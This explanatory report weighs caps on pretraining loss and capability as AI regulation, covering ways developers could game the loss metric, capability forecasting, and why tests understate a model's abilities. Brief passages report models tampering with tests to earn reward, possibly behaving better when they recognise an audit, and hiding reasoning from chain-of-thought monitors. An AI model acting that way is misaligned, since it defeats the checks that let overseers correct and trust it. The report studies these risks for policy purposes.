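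Ivanov measured how large this hidden part of progress usually is, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each, Ivanov calculated the loss of its underlying pretrained model, adjusted for the tokenizer, and then predicted the ECI score from that loss and the release date. Together, the two explained 90% of the variation in scores. Models with the same loss scored 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with loss held constant.

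By that estimate, a cap on loss alone would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this is better than nothing and may even be the right amount. The result may not carry over to the leading companies. Developers who could no longer gain from better pretraining would also put more money and talent into everything else, so progress at a constant loss would probably be faster than estimated.

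### Making the loss look worse

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought a developer under a cap could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter to the company. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to every word containing that letter, but it can otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

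A milder trick would be harder to notice. A developer could make its model give 10% of the probability at every step to a meaningless token, then ignore that token whenever the model is in use. The other probabilities would all shrink by a tenth but keep their order, so the model's answers wouldn't change. Its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. On OpenAI's scale, that would hide eight months of progress at the 2026 rate and make GPT-6.2 Astra look barely better than GPT-4.5. But an inspector who examined the probabilities would soon find the wasted 10% and could correct for it.

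Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are harder to police because developers might do the same things for legitimate reasons.

- Towards the end of pretraining, developers shrink the size of each adjustment to the weights. Changing that schedule can leave the loss higher than it need be.
- They can add a second objective to training, so that the model no longer concentrates on predicting the next token.
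- They can train a text diffusion model, which refines a whole passage in several passes instead of writing it token by token. The usual loss does not describe such a model well.
- They can let their training text drift away from the format of the test text, which makes the test harder to predict.

Kaplan argues that a developer can make a model's pretraining loss worse without weakening the model that results after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing by doing this. To get a low score on a broad index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or deliberately deceive the testers, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

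Manheim agreed that sabotage on a particular dataset would be easy but still thought loss harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Both points are reasonable because they apply to different developers. A company that wants a low loss for its own research can't easily fake one, since predicting unseen text better takes a better model, but a company that wants a high loss can get one in many ways. Today's figures come from companies that want a low loss, so they are some evidence about current models but little evidence of how a legal limit would hold up.

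Inspectors would also have to obtain the pretrained version of the model from the developer and confirm that the finished product came from it. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities that a model gives to ordinary text, so inspectors cannot recover the pretraining loss from the finished product alone.

### Whether a cap would push developers towards riskier training

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss might make AI more dangerous. Developers who had reached the limit would take a small pretrained model and apply very intense reinforcement learning to it. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

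Rewards can also strengthen behaviour that the designers did not intend. A model rewarded for passing a software test may learn to tamper with the test. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports the company's evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. More intense training would magnify the effect of each fault.

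In support, Kaplan published four models' scores on an automated alignment audit, which measures how often a model behaves contrary to its developer's intentions. Lower scores are better. All four models had gone through the same post-training process.

| Model, from the smallest pretrained base to the largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
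| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

In the audit, models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan attributes this to more intelligent models drawing broader lessons from alignment training. However, he calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls, so the audit scores would look the same whether stronger pretraining made models safer or only better at recognising an audit. Results from four models from one company cannot separate these explanations. The audit also did not compare two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and light reinforcement learning and the other with weak pretraining and heavy reinforcement learning, which is the choice that a cap on loss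 would present.

Pachocki worries that strong pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so chain-of-thought monitors cannot read it. Kaplan accepts that there is evidence for this. OpenAI found that the range of tasks its models can do without written reasoning grows as their loss falls, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning showed when told to. Kaplan replies that monitoring models will improve along with the models they monitor, and concludes that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is the greater risk. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures.

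Stein-Perlman doubts that a limit on loss would improve safety much, even if nobody gamed it, because researchers would keep discovering better training methods while their companies waited at the limit. If a company later crossed the limit, or a foreign government stole its methods, the accumulated progress could arrive all at once. Stein-Perlman would rather limit AI research itself, and also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Manheim would first halt all training until there are agreed rules, and thinks any rule that covers only pretraining is insufficient.

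## Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

A large pretraining run takes three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. A regulator who waits for tests of the finished model cannot prevent its training, so a forecast is most useful before the run starts. By then the developer has chosen how much computing power and text to use, and formulas fitted to small runs can predict the pretraining loss well from those two figures. Nobody has an equally good way to predict the model's abilities from the loss, so most forecasters extend the trend of past test scores instead.

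### From computing power to loss

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used formula for a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. By that rule, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%.

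At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted separate terms for size and data:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is a floor, an estimate of how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect model. The other two terms are the errors that come from having too few weights and too little text. A run uses about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can have more weights or more text. Two DeepMind models with similar budgets show the difference (figures rounded):

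| Model | Weights | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code.

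Forecasts over a longer range depend heavily on the fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) argued that DeepMind's published error bars were far too narrow, because they would have required more than 600,000 experiments and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. Their fit puts the floor on the loss at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a run with a thousand times Chinchilla's computing power, split evenly between more weights and more text, the original formula predicts that the loss would fall by 0.16, while the refitted one predicts 0.11.

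Both formulas also assume that the developer keeps using the same methods and the same kind of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han measured how quickly these change. They trained small models that combined each year's published model designs with each year's public training texts, from 2019 to 2025. Better text gave as much improvement as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the 2019 methods would have needed 44 times as much computing power to match the 2025 methods. The models had learned from different texts, so Patel and Han could not compare them by loss and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Their largest training run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of ControlAI's licensing threshold, so the exact ratios may not hold for the largest models.

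A regulator would therefore need small runs made with the methods planned for the big one, and only the developer has such runs. OpenAI's published curve can't replace them because it plots loss against date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for the same plot with computing power on the horizontal axis. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 because it used more computing power or because its training methods improved.

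Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that deep learning has few theories that hold reliably in conditions far from those in which researchers tested them. A scaling law can forecast a run ten thousand times larger than the runs it was based on, but only if the larger run is scaled up in the same way as the small ones.

### From loss to abilities

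OpenAI successfully extrapolated GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, but the GPT-4 Technical Report says that other abilities remained hard to predict. Its example is "hindsight neglect", a test in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, ignoring how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. It called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for example, were almost useless at arithmetic with a few digits until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

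Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the 20th power:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
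|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily, but the score in the second column stays near zero and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for choosing the right option. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps disappeared.

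A smooth score, such as accuracy per token, can be extrapolated, which helps a forecaster who already knows which ability to watch. Small forecasting errors still matter, because a model with 95% accuracy per token would get about 36% of 20-token answers entirely right, while one with 99% would get about 82%. A regulator would also want to forecast the all-or-nothing score when the danger depends on completing a whole task. A model that can complete 90% of the steps to make a pathogen may be harmless for a regulator's purposes, but one that can complete all of them is not.

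LessWrong readers debated the paper at length in *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*. One side argued that researchers can always find a smooth measure after seeing the results, and asked what the new measures had predicted in the two and a half years since. The other side answered that partial credit is a natural way to mark an answer, and expected progress to keep looking smooth when scored that way. A third view was that many sudden abilities came from test questions that had leaked into the training text. If so, forecasters would have to consider what the training text contains as well as how much of it there is.

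The same discussion includes an older complaint by the writer Gwern Branwen that a model's loss doesn't explain why it is useful when a slightly worse model is a toy. A forecaster can extrapolate the trend in loss but can't tell at what loss a model could hack computers, or which ability will come next. Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's scale in November 2026 is the same complaint applied to newer data.

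Later work found that loss is more informative than this, at least in retrospect. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a task, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under smoother scoring. That supports Pachocki's expectation that new abilities will arrive as loss falls. But researchers found each threshold by testing models on both sides of it, so they could not have known it before the first model crossed it.

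Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024 with *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. They studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose predictably with scale, but accuracy was much less predictable, because it also depends on the wrong answers. An invented question with one tempting wrong option shows how:

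| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the tempting option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.04 | Right |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.09 | Wrong |

A larger model can give the right option on a multiple-choice question four times the probability that a smaller model does, as a scaling law might forecast, and still fail if a wrong option ends up more probable. To predict the larger model's accuracy, a forecaster would also have to predict how likely each wrong option becomes. Averaging over many questions hides such reversals. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a larger model's average error rate on a collection of tasks from runs that used 20 times less computing power, in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*.

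In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced the benchmark results of about 100 public models to a few underlying ability scores, without training any models themselves. Within each family of models, these scores rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability. From GPT-4's results on simpler tests, they could also predict how well it would do as an agent carrying out tasks in several steps.

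That last result requires running the simpler tests on a finished model. A forecast made before training requires the new family's efficiency, which nobody can calculate from public data until the developer has trained some smaller models in the family. And if no model in the data has an ability, the method has no results for estimating how that ability grows.

Total scores may be easier to predict than particular abilities. Kaplan writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 allow a rough check. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.013 and the AECI, the company's internal capability index, rose by 9.5 points, or about 7 points for each 0.01. At that rate, the unreleased November model, whose loss was another 0.012 lower, should have scored about 188, and it scored 186.3.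 But the same conversion would have predicted no gain between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose loss was the same and whose scores differed by more than 10 points. The conversion works only while reinforcement learning and everything else added after pretraining keep improving in step with the loss.

### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

By 2025 developers needed a separate forecast for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). The scores of their models did not follow a power law as pretraining loss does. They rose along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling:

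score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model is halfway from R₀ to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, it gets halfway after 1,000 GPU-hours, and B is 1. It will score 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 4,000 and 56% after 9,000. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to smaller amounts of training and used it to predict the results of a 100,000-GPU-hour run.

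The ceiling is awkward for a regulator because it depends on the training method and the starting model, so a developer has to run the method for a while to estimate it. A better method can raise the ceiling. The curve describes scores on the kind of problem the model practises, which in this study is mainly mathematics. It is little help in predicting whether a model that practises mathematics and programming will also become better at deceiving people.

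This makes a forecast of a complete model weaker than a forecast of its loss. A developer may predict the loss to within a small error before pretraining begins but still not have chosen a reinforcement learning method months later. Ivanov's study of open models found that about half of their progress would have continued at a constant loss, which suggests roughly how much a forecast of loss leaves out.

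### Following the trend

The simplest alternative is to draw a line through past scores and extend it. This requires no theory of how models work and no help from developers, but it fails when the trend changes.

Epoch AI first estimated that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, had been growing 90% faster since April 2024. Its later figures, which separate reasoning models from earlier ones, show the growth rate more than doubling. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. All three analyses found that progress sped up when developers began large-scale reinforcement learning, but a regulator would have drawn a different trend line from each.

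Epoch AI then tested how well eight kinds of curve forecast, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, predicted the following six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one result and repeated. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, forecast best. Several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a single growth rate.

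Whether a forecast assumes constant or accelerating progress matters little one year ahead but a lot three years ahead. Suppose the index stands at 160 and is rising by 14 points a year. At that constant rate, it will reach 174 in one year and 202 in three. If the rate increases steadily by 7 points a year each year, the index will reach 177.5 in one year and 233.5 in three. The one-year forecasts differ by 3.5 points, less than the usual error in a leading model's score, so another year of results might not show which one is right.

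A trend for the whole industry can also mislead about a single company. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024), nostalgebraist wrote that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's best models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this reading, what looks like two industry-wide speed-ups is each company speeding up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

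Others attribute the later speed-up to AI agents that help write code and run experiments. If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising, whereas if a new training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic's new pace should hold until someone finds another method. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the large model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic favoured human research as the cause. Staff in an informal poll estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic judged that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas. AI's contribution could soon grow, though. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

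Anthropic's system cards also show how well a trend line predicts later models. For the card on Claude Opus 4.7, the company fitted a line to the AECI scores of its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month of progress. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. The two models appeared only nine days apart, but Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class, so a single line for the company mixed two kinds of product.

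Once the model existed, Anthropic tried trend lines with a bend. The pace after the bend was 28.8 points a year with the bend at Opus 4.5, and 67.4 with it at Opus 4.6, which came only two months before Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, and the next table projects from that score at each of the three paces over the five months to Fable 5.2.

| Pace assumed | Points a year | Forecast for November |
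|---|---|---|
| No bend | 13.6 | 175.6 |
| Bend at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 181.9 |
| Bend at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 198.0 |

Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. The middle forecast was closest, and the steepest was off by more than a year's progress at the old pace. Anthropic may have refitted its index in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR chart of the AECI in several ways: without lines, with public models only, with Opus models only, and with the largest model of each period. Dprkay's own fit had both a jump at Mythos and a pace 1.63 times as fast afterwards. METR had concluded that a jump alone did not explain the scores. Readers couldn't settle the matter, because Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the data behind the chart.

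### How well forecasters have done

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% in September.

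These errors are mostly in the same direction, so a regulator could correct for them by expecting progress sooner than the consensus does. But Todd's count covers 18 months of fast progress, and a correction based on that period would overshoot if progress slowed. Company leaders' forecasts are probably accurate partly because they know their own unreleased models and budgets. They also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and under a cap they would have reasons to predict slow progress.

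METR's forecasts show that a change of pace can take months to confirm. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling every seven months. It noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this. Its January 2026 update, discussed in *METR Time Horizons*, confirmed a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. For the ten months in between, a regulator would have had to choose between an outdated estimate based on six years of data and a better one based on only six models.

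In April 2025, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Extending both estimates from that point gives a horizon of about 12 hours for November 2026 at the slower pace and about 79 hours at the faster one. METR then measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. It had changed its tasks by that time, so this does not show that both estimates were wrong. But a regulator who needed the figure in advance would have had two estimates that differed by more than a factor of six.

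Epoch AI's forecast did better over a shorter period. Fable 5.2's record score in November was at the very top of the range Epoch AI had projected from its trend line in September, a fair result for a forecast two months ahead.

### When OpenAI's loss will reach 0.70

Pachocki expects transformative new abilities once loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The company's unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. The time left is the remaining gap divided by the rate at which loss is falling.

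1. The distance to 0.70 is 0.732 − 0.70 = 0.032.
2. The line that Cotra and Denain of METR fitted to the years before 2026 falls by 0.022 a year. At that speed the distance takes 0.032 ÷ 0.022 = 1.45 years, or about 17 months, which means spring 2028.
3. Their line for 2026 falls by 0.156 a year. At that speed it takes 0.032 ÷ 0.156 = 0.21 years, or about two and a half months, which means early February 2027.

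METR's other fits, at four to ten times the old speed, give two more forecasts:

| Speed of the fall | Months to 0.70 | Months to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (before 2026) | 17 | 28 |
| 0.088 a year (4 times as fast) | 4 | 7 |
| 0.156 a year (METR's main fit) | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.220 a year (10 times as fast) | 1.7 | 3 |

The three faster forecasts for 0.70 are all between mid-January and early April 2027, so the main uncertainty is whether the pace of 2026 will last. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, as gw argues, the decline should slow. At twice the old speed, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about nine months.

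Loss also falls in steps, as companies finish better models. If a run takes three or four months, a model that reaches 0.70 in early February must already have been in training when OpenAI published its figures on 22 November. A regulator who read them that day and believed the faster line would have been too late to refuse permission for the run and could only have stopped it partway.

A regulator who saw only public models, and not the unreleased one, would have expected the crossing about two months too late. The strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at 0.761, and the same calculation from there at the 2026 speed gives 4.7 months.

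The date also gives little information about danger, because Pachocki's range is only an extrapolation and the capability indexes have not sped up along with the loss.

### What a regulator could have known about Claude Mythos Preview

Suppose a regulator with the power to demand documents had existed in early 2026, and Anthropic had applied for a licence to train Mythos Preview. The regulator would have known the planned computing power, because licence applicants would have to disclose it. It could also have obtained a forecast of the pretraining loss, probably a good one, from Anthropic's small runs. Anthropic credits research by its staff for much of the model's improvement and has kept the details private. Researchers normally test such methods at small scale before using them in a large run, so the test results would probably have shown that the next model would be unusually good.

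The regulator's forecast of the index score would have been less accurate. Public trends would have put the score about six points too low, so with a cap three points above the forecast, the regulator would have allowed the training run and then banned the trained model. If it had also seen the small runs, the regulator might have expected a jump, but it would have had no earlier model of that size from which to estimate how much a lower loss raises the score.

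When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model's skill at cybersecurity caused the most alarm. Neither the loss forecast nor the index forecast would have pointed to that skill in particular. Extrapolating from earlier Claude models' results on hacking tests would have been worthwhile, but that method works only for dangers that testers have already thought to measure.

Anthropic says it gave outside reviewers more detail about the research advance than it published. The reviewers could have used that detail to forecast the model's abilities, but the model already existed when they received it.

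## Abilities that a test fails to show

A regulator can test a finished model directly instead of forecasting its abilities, but a test shows only what the model did with the tools, instructions and time that the testers gave it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testers can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a test computer without having memorised the answer can break into computers of that kind, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out. Enforcing a cap requires an upper bound, because the regulator has to establish that a model does not exceed the cap.

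### Why a failure proves little

Getting a model to show its best performance is called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo tried to exploit security flaws in software. At first it exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then gave it a better scaffold, which is the software around a model that supplies tools and structures its work. With that scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A 50% limit would have allowed the model based on the first result and banned it based on the later ones.

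Models also fail for trivial reasons. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 several times spent most of an attempt running a script that never printed its results. When Anthropic ran an exercise to judge the biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams reported serious problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model is below the company's higher danger threshold, but expects that somebody will eventually find a way round the usual failures and doubts that such exercises will detect this in advance.

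A model can also learn a missing skill during a task from the material it is working with. A system that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might therefore still complete the whole task.

How much a missed ability matters depends on who would use it. If the danger is a human attacker, testers need to find only what such an attacker could get out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart think that is possible in principle, though they consider current testing far from good enough. If the danger is a system acting on its own, which supporters of a cap on superintelligence fear most, the system may be better at using its abilities than the testers are at finding them.

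### Gains expressed as extra training

Work on the size of these hidden gains goes back several years. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed 14 techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Because points on different benchmarks are not comparable, Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into computing power:

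1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computing power C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20.

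| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on several benchmarks | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
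| Running the model as an agent with memory and sub-tasks | more than 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |

Most of the gains were above 5, and the extra training usually used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of ControlAI's licensing threshold, a technique with a gain of 5 would make it perform on the relevant benchmark like a model trained with 2.5 times the threshold. Many organisations that can't afford a large training run can afford these techniques.

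The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with nearly everything, so a broad index would rise by less than the table suggests. Developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, so the 2023 figures do not show how much untapped ability a current model has.

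### Larger budgets for the same model

More recent studies let a finished model work for longer and measure how much its score rises. They limit the work with a token budget, the total amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They raised the budgets far above the usual level for some benchmarks and slightly above it for others. They also let the models revise and resubmit their answers, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. The gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points, and the gains in the two columns overlap.

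| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from first answer to best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
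| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The last column also makes the models look better than they are, because they get credit if any of their answers was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who took the final answer would gain less.

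Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 when it was not. Most people who ask an AI a hard question cannot tell it whether the answer is correct, but someone trying to break into a computer can, because the attempt either works or fails. A regulator should therefore expect tests to miss larger gains in hacking than in medical advice.

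AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Under an eight-hour limit on that measure, these models would be allowed if tested at the smaller budget and banned if tested at the larger one. Runs at the larger budget cost AISI about $10 each on average and never more than $60.

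Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. If a regulator enforced a one-month limit but allowed only a few million tokens per attempt, a model would fail almost every month-long task, even those it could finish with more tokens. If a $60 run uses all 50 million tokens, a billion tokens cost about $1,200. Five attempts at each of 30 tasks would then cost $180,000 for every billion tokens that an attempt needs. A government could afford that, and it would probably be much cheaper than paying people to do the same tasks for comparison.

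Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. On the same cybersecurity tasks, the past year's trend was about 60% steeper at the larger token budget. A regulator who kept the same testing budget every year would underestimate each generation by more than the last, and so would underestimate the rate of progress.

### How a legal model crosses the cap

Suppose a cap forbids any model that can complete more than 70 of 100 secret tasks. A developer submits a model, and the regulator gives it one attempt at each task with a modest token budget. The model always succeeds on 30 tasks and succeeds half the time on another 30. With enough tokens, it would also succeed half the time on 20 longer tasks, but it runs out. It can't do the last 20.

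The model completes 45 tasks, far below the cap, and the regulator licenses it. After its release, customers give it a larger budget, let it try each task three times, and keep any attempt that works. If the model solves a task half the time, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The table shows the expected number of tasks completed, to the nearest whole task.

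| Kind of task | Regulator's test | Larger budget only | Three attempts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds (30) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Succeeds half the time (30) | 15 | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Runs out of tokens in the test (20) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Never succeeds (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 56 | 74 |

The model is now above the cap, although nobody has changed its weights. Its training compute and pretraining loss are the same as when it was licensed. A regulator who had tested the two changes separately and added the gains would have predicted 66, still under the cap. The combined gain is larger because the extra attempts also help on the long tasks that the larger budget made possible.

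A careful regulator could have run all four columns before granting the licence, but could not have tried a scaffold that nobody had yet written. Changing only the scaffold can change scores a good deal. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), one scaffold change, which made an AI agent stop and report its difficulties before continuing, raised scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the same model. The better scaffolds also spent more on computation, but the experiment could not show whether this raised their scores, because an agent that does well reaches further levels and so spends more.

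AI models can now write such scaffolds themselves. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which a stronger model wrote one for a weaker model, using a median of five trial evaluations. The weaker model's results improved greatly without retraining and came closer to those of much stronger models. The release of a stronger model anywhere could therefore increase the capabilities of older models that a regulator has already licensed. The regulator could retest them, but would find a breach only after it had happened, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

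### Attempts to find the ceiling

The simplest reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that testers should try harder. Testers can have advantages that outsiders lack, such as versions of the model without safety training, which don't refuse dangerous requests. If the best-equipped testers cannot get a dangerous result, a worse-equipped attacker probably can't either. This argument holds only while testers keep their advantage. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, attackers have the same access as the testers, and a hostile state may have more specialists and more money.

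Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on the skill that worries them. Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the original training, and it should reveal an ability that the model has but doesn't normally use. Barnett and Thiergart object that testers need examples to train on, and nobody has examples of the superhuman skills that a cap on superintelligence is about. The objection is weaker where a computer can check the result, because reinforcement learning can reward success without examples. It still applies to skills such as strategy or persuasion, which no automatic checker can judge reliably.

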